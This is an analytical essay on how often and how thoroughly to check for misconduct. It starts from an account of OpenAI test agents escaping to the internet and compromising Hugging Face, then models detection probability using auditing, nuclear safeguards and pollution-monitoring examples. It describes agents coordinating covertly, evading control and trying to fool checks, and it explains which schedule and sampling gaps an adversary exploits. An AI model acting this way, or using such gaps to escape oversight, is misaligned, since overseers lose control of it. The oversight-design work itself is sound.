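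The 77 hours between the agents' return to the internet and the compromise of Hugging Face were long enough for people to act. Daily reviews would have taken place at least three times in that period. A weekly review would have had a slightly less than even chance of taking place in time, and a monthly one would probably have come too late. Reviewers would also have needed to recognise what they saw and stop the runs before the compromise.

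The overseer has less time if the count starts when the agents are already inside and the aim is to prevent a later, more serious harm. Hugging Face had eleven and a half hours between the first loss of internal data and the first hostile command on its servers, and a daily review could easily have missed that window. The compromise also began on a Saturday, and a check made every working day leaves a three-day gap between Friday and Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

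It is hard to judge from one incident how typical these times are, especially when the incident became famous because it went so far. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The figure also doesn't show how long each loss of control lasted, which an overseer would need to know to set a schedule.

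### Warnings that came in time

OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. More than six weeks beforehand, an internal team saw them exchanging messages and using the internet. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before they reached it, and the shutdown of 5 July came more than five days before.

The alert of 27 June is the most troubling, because the on-call staff understood much of what was happening. They found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service as a message board and as a route through the network, but still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice. The test was meant to make agents attack software, so the staff may have taken an alert about an attack as a sign that the test was working as intended.

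On 5 July the staff acted within the day, but mainly to repair the weakness in the service. Testing resumed two days later with agents that were just as inclined to look for another weakness. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* more bluntly describes them as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. Hindsight may make the staff look worse than they were. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and advice that was wrong on 27 June might have been right on most other days. METR cannot settle this because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's detection and response. But pausing one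 internal test would probably have done little harm, even if the alert had been false.

As at SVB, checking more often would have helped little in June, because OpenAI's tool had already caught the agents and the failure was in how people interpreted the alert.

### Would better monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI has since expanded its use of monitors that read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. It was not running them on these tests in July. OpenAI said in its August report that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

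In October the company described what happened when it replayed the recorded activity through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Such an alert would have come much earlier than one eight days after the breach.

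The claim is OpenAI's own counterfactual, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that nobody has published an independent check of it. OpenAI also built the new system after it knew what these agents had done, and a monitor may do better on a known incident than on the next one. By OpenAI's own timeline, the agents were back on the internet 77 hours before the breach, so a lead of just over 30 hours suggests that, in the replay, OpenAI counted from a later escape on the night of 9 July.

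The replay also does not test how staff would have responded. It can show that a page would have gone out, but someone would still have had to read it and stop the run, and the staff who received the 27 June alert had two weeks to do that. OpenAI has tried to address this with a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

A real case from September is better evidence than the replay. A model reached the live internet during a training run. According to Business Today, OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. California's complaint describes what may be the same episode, dated 20 September. The state alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened, IBTimes UK reports. No court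 has tested the allegation. If it is accurate and both accounts describe the same event, OpenAI had cut its detection delay from days to minutes, and nearly all the agent's time on the live internet fell between detection and intervention.

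## Setting how often and how much to check

An overseer can check more often, check more thoroughly or respond faster. How much each helps depends on whether the harm builds up slowly or is over within days. Simple probability gives a rough estimate in both cases.

### How long misconduct lasts before anyone finds it

Suppose inspectors visit at a fixed check interval T, and each visit has a probability q of uncovering any misconduct that is under way. If the misconduct starts at a random moment, the next visit is on average half an interval away. The inspectors need 1/q visits on average before one succeeds, and each visit after the first adds a full interval. The expected detection delay is therefore:

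T/2 + (1/q − 1) × T = T × (1/q − 1/2)

If auditors visit once a year and have an even chance of catching the fraud each time, the average delay before they catch it is 12 × (2 − 1/2), or 18 months. The ACFE gives the typical loss as $9,400 a month, so the fraud would cost about $169,000.

This example illustrates the formula and is not fitted to data. Its result only coincidentally matches the ACFE's median for frauds that external auditors found, because the formula gives a mean and nobody has measured q for those audits.

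Delays also vary widely around the average. If each yearly visit has a 50% chance of catching a fraud, one fraud in eight would survive three visits and so last more than two years. If q is only 27%, as with the yearly sample of 60 payments in the clerk's case, the expected delay is more than three years.

Checking twice as often would cut the expected delay from 18 months to nine. Keeping the visits yearly but making them certain to succeed would cut it to six. Doubling the chance of success, q, always shortens the delay more than halving the interval, T, does. The difference is a quarter of the original interval, which is small relative to the total delay when a check is unlikely to succeed. If each yearly visit has a 10% chance of success, the expected delay is 114 months. Doubling that chance cuts it to 54 months and visiting twice as often cuts it to 57, so the overseer may as well choose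 whichever is cheaper.

Doctors face the same choice when they screen healthy people for cancer. *The Impact of Model Assumptions on Personalized Lung Cancer Screening Recommendations* compares several models of the disease. Models with a higher assumed test sensitivity are more likely to produce recommendations for longer intervals between screenings.

The best interval between checks also depends on what they cost. Suppose a fraud starts on average once every ten years and loses $9,400 a month, and a check with an even chance of finding it costs $10,000. If the company checks every T months, it spends 10,000/T a month on checks. It also expects to lose about 117.5 × T a month to fraud, which is the monthly chance of a new fraud (1/120) times $9,400 times the expected delay of 1.5 × T. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which happens when T is a little over nine months.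 Because the best interval shrinks with the square root of the monthly loss, a fraud that drained money ten times as fast would justify checking only about three times as often.

### Harm that finishes between two checks

The delay formula suits a theft that continues until someone stops it. If the harm is complete after three days, cutting the average delay from 18 months to nine prevents almost none of it. The overseer then needs to know how likely a check is to happen during those three days, early enough for someone to act on what it finds.

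Maintenance engineers, who have worked on this problem for decades, divide a machine's failure into two stages. The machine runs normally until a noticeable defect appears, then runs with the defect until it breaks down. An inspector can prevent the breakdown only by arriving during the second stage. *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) applied this idea to industrial plants. Engineers call the length of the second stage the "delay time", so it corresponds to the harm window, not the detection delay.

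If the harm window is D and the response time is R, inspectors have to discover the misconduct within the first D − R. When D is shorter than T, at most one check can fall in that period, and the chance that one does is (D − R)/T. The chance of stopping the harm is therefore:

q × (D − R)/T

If the response takes at least as long as the harm, the chance is zero however good the check is. The table gives results for a harm window of three days and a check that never misses.

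| Check interval | Chance of stopping the harm with an immediate response | With a one-day response |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| One month | 10% | 7% |
| One week | 43% | 29% |
| One day | 100% | 100% |

Taking a day to respond cuts the chance of preventing harm by a third when checks are a week or more apart. An overseer who checks weekly and takes a day to respond could recover that third by responding at once or by checking every 4.7 days. A slow response matters less when the harm window is longer. In the Hugging Face incident, a response time of five and a half hours would have lowered a weekly review's chance of preventing the breach only from 46% to 43%.

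In the table, daily checks have a 100% chance of stopping the harm only because each check is treated as perfect. If each check has a 50% chance of success and the response takes a day, daily checks give the overseer two attempts and a 75% chance of stopping the harm. To get above 95%, the overseer needs five attempts in the two days available, or one about every nine and a half hours.

Fast harm also changes which intervals are worth paying for. Suppose a harm of $1 million happens on average once a year, and inspectors can prevent it only if they discover it within two days. Each perfect check then prevents an expected loss of about $5,500 ($1 million × 2/365), whether checks are weekly, monthly or yearly. A monthly check is never the best choice for preventing this harm. If a check costs less than $5,500, the company should run one at least every two days, and if it costs more, no interval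 is worthwhile for prevention.

Harm windows vary, so planning for the average one is risky. Cancer researchers use the term "sojourn time" for the period in which a test could detect a tumour that has not yet caused symptoms. *Estimation of screening test (Hemoccult®) sensitivity in colorectal cancer mass screening* puts the mean sojourn time for bowel cancer at about two years. But if the times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common, about 40% of the cancers have a sojourn time under one year. If harm windows averaged a year and varied in the same way, a perfect annual check with an immediate response would catch only 63% of cases in time.

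Short windows are also easy to overlook in past records. *The screening mammography paradox* explains that doctors who screen for breast cancer find tumours in proportion to how long they are detectable before causing symptoms, so the tumours they find are disproportionately slow-growing rather than aggressive. Likewise, auditors doing perfect annual checks are about 60 times as likely to catch a six-month scheme while it is under way as a three-day one. A company that estimates its harm windows from the schemes its auditors interrupted will probably overestimate how much time it has.

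### How many records to sample

Inspectors who arrive in time may still miss the misconduct if they look at only some of the records. Suppose they read a randomly chosen share s of the records, and k of all the records are bad. The chance that the sample misses any one bad record is 1 − s, so the chance that it includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

A 5% sample has a 93% chance of including at least one of the 52 false invoices that the clerk would send in a year, but a 5% chance of including a harmful action that happens only once.

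| Number of bad records | Chance with a 1% sample | Chance with a 5% sample | Chance with a 20% sample | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% | 45% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 93% | 22% |
| 52 | 41% | 93% | Over 99.9% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.6% |

The formula does not include time, so if an AI agent sent all 52 invoices in one afternoon, a 5% sample of the year's payments would still have a 93% chance of including at least one. A clerk who spent the whole year preparing one perfect invoice would have a 95% chance of escaping the sample. Human fraud is easy to catch by sampling mainly because people repeat it. Its slowness helps by leaving time to stop the fraud after someone discovers it.

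Sampling therefore offers little protection against an AI agent that can do its damage in one step, such as by deleting a database or sending a password to an outsider. The overseer would have to review nearly every action, which causes more false alarms, or find a way to pick out the dangerous ones.

An overseer who knows which actions are dangerous can sample them more heavily. A company might check every payment above $50,000 and 5% of the rest, so that even a single false invoice for $100,000 would be checked. Similarly, the overseer of an AI agent could read every command that deletes data or changes access rights. This method fails if the harmful action looks routine.

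Sampling is also more likely to catch harm that takes many steps. A 1% sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one step from an attack with 500 recognisable steps. But a step counts towards k only if a reviewer who saw it alone would realise that something was wrong. An agent that reads a file may be doing its job or preparing a theft, and the record of the action may look the same in both cases.

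Reviewers do not recognise every false invoice they read. If they have an even chance of recognising each one, the effective sample falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching the clerk drops from 93% to 73%. The chance is lower still if a reviewer who misses one false invoice is more likely to miss the next.

### When every check misses the same thing

That assumption is often wrong. The clerk probably forges all 52 invoices in the same way, so a reviewer who accepts one may well accept them all. If there is a 50% chance that the reviewer can recognise this kind of forgery, the chance of catching the clerk is half of 93%, or about 47%.

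Repeated visits have the same weakness. If each visit has an independent 50% chance of finding a scheme, five visits will find it 97% of the time. But if inspectors always find the same half of schemes and always miss the other half, the first visit will find 50% and the next four will add nothing. The inspectors who kept accepting Madoff's explanations were closer to the second case.

A single trial of a check can't show whether its misses are independent or whether it always misses the same schemes, because it finds half of them in either case. To find out, the overseer could plant some test cases and check the missed ones again. If the misses were independent, about half of those should turn up the second time. If almost none do, the overseer needs a different check rather than more frequent ones. Even a weak one may help. If the original check always misses half the schemes, adding another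 that finds 30% of those would raise the total found from 50% to 65%.

A study of breast screening illustrates how much can depend on what inspectors never see. *Recovery of the breast screening programme following pandemic-related delays* models 10,000 people invited for screening between the ages of 50 and 70. For slow-growing tumours, with a mean sojourn time of five years, it gives these results:

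| Share of people who attend | Interval between screenings | Cancers found at repeat screenings | Cancers among people who do not attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Three years | 168 | 313 |
| 46% | Four years | 170 | 313 |
| 46% | Five years | 156 | 313 |
| 62% | Three years | 228 | 220 |
| 62% | Four years | 230 | 220 |

Inviting people more often does not help those who never attend. Raising attendance to 62% finds far more cancers, even if the programme also lengthens the interval from three years to four. The pattern is similar for fast-growing tumours with a mean sojourn time of two and a half years, but the absolute gain is smaller, from 54 cancers found to 75. These figures are modelled and don't measure lives saved. For an overseer of AI agents, a system that keeps no records is like a patient who never attends, and reviewing the other systems twice as often does not help to check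 it.

People who know what inspectors look at can create such gaps on purpose. If the company reads every payment above $50,000, a thief will ask for $49,000. If the 5% sample leaves out payments to long-standing suppliers, a thief will bribe one of them, making the relevant value of s zero. AI agents may do this too. Agents in OpenAI's tests spent days looking for ways to fool a check that they wrongly believed existed. The formulas therefore give reasonable estimates for accidents and careless misconduct but are too optimistic for an adversary who has studied the checks.

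### Nuclear inspections and the time it takes to make a weapon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It bases the time between inspections on an explicit estimate of the harm window, which few other inspectors do.

The IAEA starts from the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary range from about a week to a year. The 2001 edition sets out timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion, which the agency uses to decide how often to inspect.

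| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

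The International Atomic Energy Agency's concern is a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

The conversion times assume a worst case in which the country already has every factory it needs, has practised with substitute materials and has built the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA may accept a longer interval where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

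The agency decides separately how thorough an inspection should be. Its sampling plans aim for a detection probability of either 90% or 20%, and it usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less. It also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a country takes a significant quantity all at once, from the taking of small amounts over a longer period. The timeliness goals apply to abrupt diversion. To detect slow diversion, inspectors compare all the material that entered and left a site over a period with what is still there. A company could similarly check its AI agents frequently for a single large harm and review their actions over a longer period for many small ones.

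The goals only roughly match the speed of the harm. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, examined them in a paper for a nuclear safeguards conference, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). He accepted seven to ten days as a reasonable estimate for metal, and calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he found it puzzling that the agency allowed a month for detection.

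With a ten-day window and monthly inspections that each have a 90% chance of detecting the diversion, the harm-window formula gives inspectors only about a 30% chance of discovering it before the parts are finished. The chance of stopping the country from making the parts is that high only if the response is immediate. Cochran argued that even the IAEA's own reporting, first to its board and then to the UN Security Council, would take too long, and that diplomatic pressure would take longer still. If the response takes more than ten days, the chance of stopping the country is zero.

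His objection is strong if inspections are meant to stop a country that is fully prepared to build a bomb. It is weaker if they are meant to deter, which is also part of the agency's formal objective, because a government may not want to be caught even after it has built a bomb. Few governments are also likely to have everything ready in advance. A one-month goal may be a reasonable compromise between these aims and the cost of inspections, but it doesn't guarantee that inspectors will arrive in time.

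Cochran added that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. The shortfall may have been fairly small. In 2000, the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals at 85% of facilities with the kinds of material in the first three rows of the table, and partly met them at another 7%, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD, 2017).

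Inspectors can also arrive on time and still miss a diversion. The agency's list of ways to conceal one includes borrowing material from another site during an inspection and replacing missing fuel with dummies. If inspectors visit one site at a time, they may count the same material twice. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, Cochran put the unexplained difference between the records and the stock at 0.5–1% of everything that passes through. He estimated that a country with a large plant could take enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month without a noticeable loss. Measuring the stock more often with the same instruments would not necessarily reveal such a loss.

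A schedule also depends on whether inspectors can get in. In June 2025 the IAEA stopped inspections in Iran when Israel attacked several nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation soon afterwards. The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which inspectors should verify every month. By November, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stocks at the attacked sites, so it could no longer work out the current amounts by updating its last count. A year later, inspectors still had no access to those sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and the monthly check was more than a year overdue.

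The IAEA's 2001 glossary lists a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly that needs resolving. Overseers of AI agents could similarly treat a missing log or a cancelled review as a warning. Otherwise, checks scheduled monthly or yearly may happen much less often without anyone deciding to change the schedule.

### How quickly a bank examination goes out of date

An overseer may have no good estimate of the harm window, especially if many different things could go wrong. The overseer can instead measure how long the findings of one check remain useful and repeat the check before they expire.

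Hirtle and Lopez, two Federal Reserve economists, did this for US banks in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations* (1999). They used the ratings that examiners gave banks between 1989 and 1995, on a scale from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). The data covered about 4,000 to 9,000 full examinations a year.

The economists built two statistical models to predict a bank's next rating. One used the financial figures that banks regularly report to supervisors, and the other added the rating from the previous examination. They fitted each model to one year's examinations and tested it on the next year's. If the old rating improved the prediction, it must still have contained information about the bank's condition that the reported figures did not.

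The old ratings stopped improving the predictions after one and a half to three years. In the test on 1990 examinations, the model with the old rating predicted about 75% of new ratings correctly when that rating was no more than a year and a half old, compared with 67% for the model without it. For older ratings, both models were right only about 40% of the time. In most years, using a rating more than three years old made the predictions worse.

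When examiners rated a bank 3, 4 or 5, the rating stayed useful for only three to six quarters. Ratings in general also went out of date faster in the early 1990s, when many US banks were in trouble. Both results suggest supervisors should visit sooner when conditions change quickly.

Six to twelve quarters is an upper limit on the interval between examinations, because by then the old examination adds nothing. Supervisors should return while it is still useful, and Hirtle and Lopez judged the yearly examinations that Congress had required since 1991 to be reasonable. *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* (Lopez, 1999) describes how some agencies had moved from yearly examinations to one every two years in the early to mid-1980s to save on staff. A later report by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, concluded that the staff cuts had made it harder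 to detect problems early enough to correct them.

The study has two weaknesses as a guide to preventing harm. First, supervisors did not choose examination dates at random. They could visit a bank early if it worried them, so banks with old ratings may have differed from the others in ways the models did not capture. Second, the study predicted a bank's next rating rather than its collapse. Hirtle and Lopez cite Cole and Gunther, who found that public financial data predicted bank failures better than an examiner's rating once the rating was more than one or two quarters old. On that evidence, a supervisor whose main aim is to prevent failures should not rely on a year-old examination.

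The same method could work for AI agents. An overseer could repeat a set of safety tests at different intervals and see how well earlier results predict later ones. But a bank's condition usually changes gradually, whereas a company can replace the model behind an agent, or give the agent a new tool, in a day. The earlier results may then be out of date immediately, so the overseer should repeat the tests after every such change as well as at fixed intervals.

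## Fixed dates or surprise: choosing when to check

The formulas for fast harm assume that misconduct starts at a random moment, but a clerk who knows that the auditors come every January can time misconduct around their visit. The overseer therefore has to decide how likely a check should be and whether to reveal its timing in advance.

### How likely a check has to be

Suppose someone can gain g by cheating. With probability c, inspectors catch the cheater, who then loses the gain and pays a penalty P. Cheating brings (1 − c) × g − c × P on average, so it does not pay if:

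c ≥ g/(g + P)

If the gain is $100,000 and the penalty is $400,000, c must be at least 0.2. A check that finds misconduct only half the time must then happen with a probability of at least 0.4.

A larger penalty allows fewer checks. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) credits the economist Gary Becker with beginning the study of this kind of deterrence in 1968. With a penalty of $1.9 million, a 5% chance of getting caught would be enough. A 5% sample gives that chance of catching a single harmful action. But few clerks could pay $1.9 million. If the most a clerk can lose is $50,000, the chance of getting caught, c, has to be at least 0.67, so even checking every time cannot deter the clerk if each check has only a 50% chance of finding misconduct.

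Speed makes deterrence harder, because a fast cheater may have spent or hidden the money before anyone looks. If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, c has to be at least g/P. In the example, that raises the required chance from 0.2 to 0.25, so the overseer has to check 50% of the time instead of 40%.

Economists treat this as a game because inspectors have a choice too. If everyone is honest, the checks find nothing and inspectors are tempted to skip them, and then cheating pays again. Suppose a check costs $10,000, finds cheating half the time when there is any, and recovers $100,000 when it does. The check is then worth its cost only if at least a fifth of people cheat. The stable outcome is that a fifth of people cheat and inspectors check 40% of the time. A heavier penalty lets inspectors check less often but doesn't change the share of people who cheat, unless the inspectors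 keep the penalties. An overseer can do better by committing to a rate slightly above 40% and keeping to it even in years when the checks find nothing.

### What a known date gives away

An overseer can check at the same average rate on fixed dates or at random times. Suppose checks happen about once every six days, always detect the problem and lead to an immediate response, and the harm takes three days.

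| Schedule | Chance of stopping harm that starts at a random time | Chance if someone times the harm to avoid known checks | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 50% | 0% | 6 days |
| A one-in-six chance each day | 42% | 42% | No limit |
| Every twelfth day, plus a one-in-twelve chance on the other days | 42% | 23% | 12 days |

Fixed check dates work slightly better than random ones against accidents, but they give no protection against someone who starts the day after a check. Random dates prevent anyone from counting on a gap after a check, but they make the gaps uneven, and about 8% of the gaps would last longer than two weeks. Slow misconduct also takes longer to detect on average with random dates. If each audit had an even chance of finding a fraud, detection would take an average of 24 months with audits at random moments averaging one a year, compared with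 18 months with audits on a fixed yearly date. The mixed schedule in the last row uses slightly fewer checks than the others and limits the length of the gaps, but it gives up some protection against a well-timed harm.

The risk of announcing a date also depends on whether the check covers past records or only present conditions. An auditor who reads a complete audit trail in January can find a false invoice from any month, so no month is safe for a dishonest clerk, although knowing the date gives the clerk time to forge a delivery note or resign. A restaurant inspector sees only the kitchen as it is that day, so a restaurant that knows the date can clean up just for the visit.

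Published accounts can have the same weakness as the kitchen inspection, because a balance sheet shows a company's finances on a single date. Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that failed in September 2008, exploited this with transactions it called Repo 105. Shortly before the end of a quarter, it handed over securities for cash and promised to buy them back within days. This was effectively a loan, but Lehman booked it as a sale and used the cash to pay off other debts, so it looked less indebted on the reporting date. After that date, it borrowed again to buy the securities back. The bankruptcy court's examiner found that Lehman had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet this way at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008. Lehman would have found it much harder to disguise its debt if it had been required to report the average over the quarter.

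### When random checks are cheaper, and when fixed ones are

Varas and colleagues call this "window dressing" and use a model to show how a regulator can avoid it at the lowest cost. The regulator inspects a firm whose quality is either high or low. Quality changes at random moments, but the firm's effort makes it more likely to be high. Customers learn the true quality only from inspections, and the firm earns more when they think well of it. The model has no fines, and it assumes the regulator commits to a schedule in advance and wants the firm to exert full effort at all times.

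If effort is all that matters to the regulator, the best schedule has the same chance of an inspection at every moment. The firm works today because an inspector may soon see the result. With fixed dates, this incentive is weakest just after an inspection. The regulator has to shorten the interval until the firm has enough incentive to work even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. A constant chance provides just enough incentive every day, so the regulator wastes no inspections.

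The answer changes if the regulator also needs to know how good the firm is. Immediately after an inspection, the regulator would learn almost nothing from a second visit. The information then goes out of date, much as the bank ratings did, and after a set time another visit becomes worthwhile. Fixed intervals are therefore best when information is the main concern.

A regulator that needs both effort from firms and information about them should combine fixed dates with random inspections. It leaves recently inspected firms alone for a set period, inspects some of them as soon as the period ends and puts the rest in a pool from which it draws at random. Varas and colleagues compare this with current practice. Restaurant hygiene inspectors usually come unannounced, because a kitchen is easy to clean for a day. US aviation rules require some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, because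 airlines already have strong reasons to want safe aircraft and the checks are mainly meant to find faults.

The quiet period is risky if harm can begin and end within it. In the model, a firm still has some reason to work during that time because poor quality may last until the next visit, but someone who can steal $100,000 in an afternoon and leave no lasting trace has no such reason.

Economists have also modelled cases where evidence of shirking lasts, so an inspection reveals whether a worker has ever shirked. A worker who fails the inspection loses the job, and the employer again commits to a schedule. If shirking has no effect on how long the job would otherwise last, fixed and random dates work equally well. If shirking does affect this, the better choice depends on what ends the job.

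Suppose a technician has to keep a machine running. A maintained machine never breaks, but a neglected one has a 50% chance of breaking down each month, which ends the job. If the employer announces an inspection after two months, a technician who neglects the machine has only a 25% chance of still having a job to lose by then. If the inspection is equally likely after one month or three, the average date is the same but the chance rises to 31%. Surprise therefore deters neglect more for the same number of inspections. But if the first month passed without an inspection, the technician would know that the inspection was two months away, so the best schedule keeps the chance of an inspection the same at every moment.

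For a researcher working towards a discovery, the fixed date is better because it deters idleness about as well as the random one and costs the employer less. Suppose each month of honest work has a 50% chance of finishing the project, and an idle researcher never finishes. An idle researcher will then face the inspection whichever date the employer chooses. The employer pays to inspect an honest researcher only if the project is still going, and the chance of that is 25% with a fixed date after two months and 31% with the random date.

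Most oversight of AI agents is closer to the technician's case, since the aim is to prevent a breakdown. But if shirking leaves evidence only occasionally, a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new, so the employer should space inspections out. Fixed dates can then be best even for a technician, as long as neglect does not cause breakdowns too quickly.

Predictable checks can also work better when the budget is small. Varas and colleagues cite the economist Edward Lazear's result that monitoring should be predictable if it is very expensive and random otherwise. Suppose an overseer can afford ten perfect checks in 100 days, and deterring cheating takes a 20% chance of a check on any given day. If the checks are spread at random over all 100 days, the chance is only 10% and nobody is deterred. If the overseer announces that all ten will fall at random within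 a particular 50 days, the chance on those days rises to 20% and people behave during them. This makes sense only if misconduct on the other 50 days is tolerable.

These arguments for surprise all hold only if the inspector keeps to the plan. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, model an inspector who cannot commit to a plan and who relies on the other party to report its own failures. They find that the inspector gets the most compliance from fixed inspection cycles that stop while the other party admits to a problem. Random checks are hard to trust without commitment, partly because nobody can tell whether the inspector skipped a check or none was drawn, whereas a missed fixed date is obvious. An overseer who uses surprise checks should therefore record each draw so that someone else can later confirm that the checks took place.

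### Cleaner air on monitored days

The best evidence that people exploit a known schedule comes from air pollution in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particles in the air and can impose costly requirements on areas that exceed the limits. According to EPA figures from 1993, a monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year if it measured every day and $21,000 if it measured every sixth day. The EPA therefore allowed many sites to measure only every sixth day, and it published the calendar a year ahead.

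Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that ran their monitors every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. A six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn, so weekly routines cannot explain the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired.

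The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. People apparently timed their pollution around the monitoring schedule when they had most to gain from doing so. They seem to have cut back briefly on monitored days instead of moving pollution to the days in between.

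The satellite data do not show who cut back. Zou found that, across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask residents to pollute less, so the governments that would suffer from a bad reading may have helped coordinate the cuts.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a larger gap. At sites that measured every third day, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on average on days when the monitor was off. The air was worse on average on unmonitored days at 35.7% of the sites that measured intermittently. That share is hard to interpret, because chance alone would make the air at least slightly worse on those days at about half of all sites. More telling, 18% of the sites with worse air on unmonitored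 days would have shown their area breaking the limit if they had counted the pollution they missed.

Pollution was also about 4% higher on days when monitors meant to run every day were off. Factories could not have planned for those days from a published calendar. The inspector general warned that local agencies could switch monitors off when they expected high pollution, though the analysis did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site. Some monitors may fail more often in smoke or bad weather.

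The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency share the calendar only with the state, local and tribal agencies that run the monitors and with their laboratories. The EPA agreed and had already made this change when the evaluation came out. Factories can no longer see the dates, but the local agencies still can, and they have a reason to want low readings too. The office's second recommendation was to screen sites regularly against an independent source of measurements, which deals with that problem better.

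### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

An audit can deter people even when they know it is coming. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the government normally audited 4% of such projects. The government told a randomly chosen group of villages that it would definitely audit their projects. Olken measured missing spending as the gap between a village's official spending and engineers' independent estimate of what the road should have cost. The announcement reduced the missing share by eight percentage points, more than enough to justify the cost of the audits.

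The experiment also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. According to J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, organisers invited ordinary villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in some villages also handed out anonymous comment forms. These measures reduced missing wages but had little effect on missing spending overall.

Announced audits suit roads because the evidence lasts. An official who knows the date cannot easily put missing gravel back into a finished road, but a factory that knows the date can cut its emissions for a day. The result is good evidence that a near-certain audit deters more than an unlikely one, but it does not show whether a 40% chance would have deterred almost as much, or whether a surprise audit would have deterred more.

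Brazil used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal funds. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020) gives the sample as 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. Because the lottery decided which municipalities had an earlier audit, the difference is unlikely to come from auditors choosing places where they expected trouble.

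The 8% reduction is the effect of having been audited. Unaudited municipalities were also in the lottery, and the threat of an audit may have deterred their politicians too, so the programme's total effect could be larger. Using a model fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues attribute the reduction mostly to politicians' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, which would include prosecution.

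Audits that deter elected officials may have less effect on unelected ones. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied bureaucrats under the same programme. The only improvement they found was a short-run one in management practices, which lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities, even though Brazilian law allows severe punishments.

### What companies report about surprise audits

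Companies that use surprise audits tend to lose less to fraud. In the ACFE's 2026 study, 44% of the victim organisations used them. Their median loss was $74,000, compared with $149,000 at the others, and the frauds against them typically lasted eight months instead of 16. No other control was associated with a larger fall in duration.

Surprise audits are more common at larger organisations (52% of those with at least 100 employees, against 16% of smaller ones), but size alone explains little of the difference in losses. The median loss was $126,000 at the smallest organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at the rest. Other safeguards are a more plausible explanation, and the same is true of the similar figures for data monitoring and codes of conduct.

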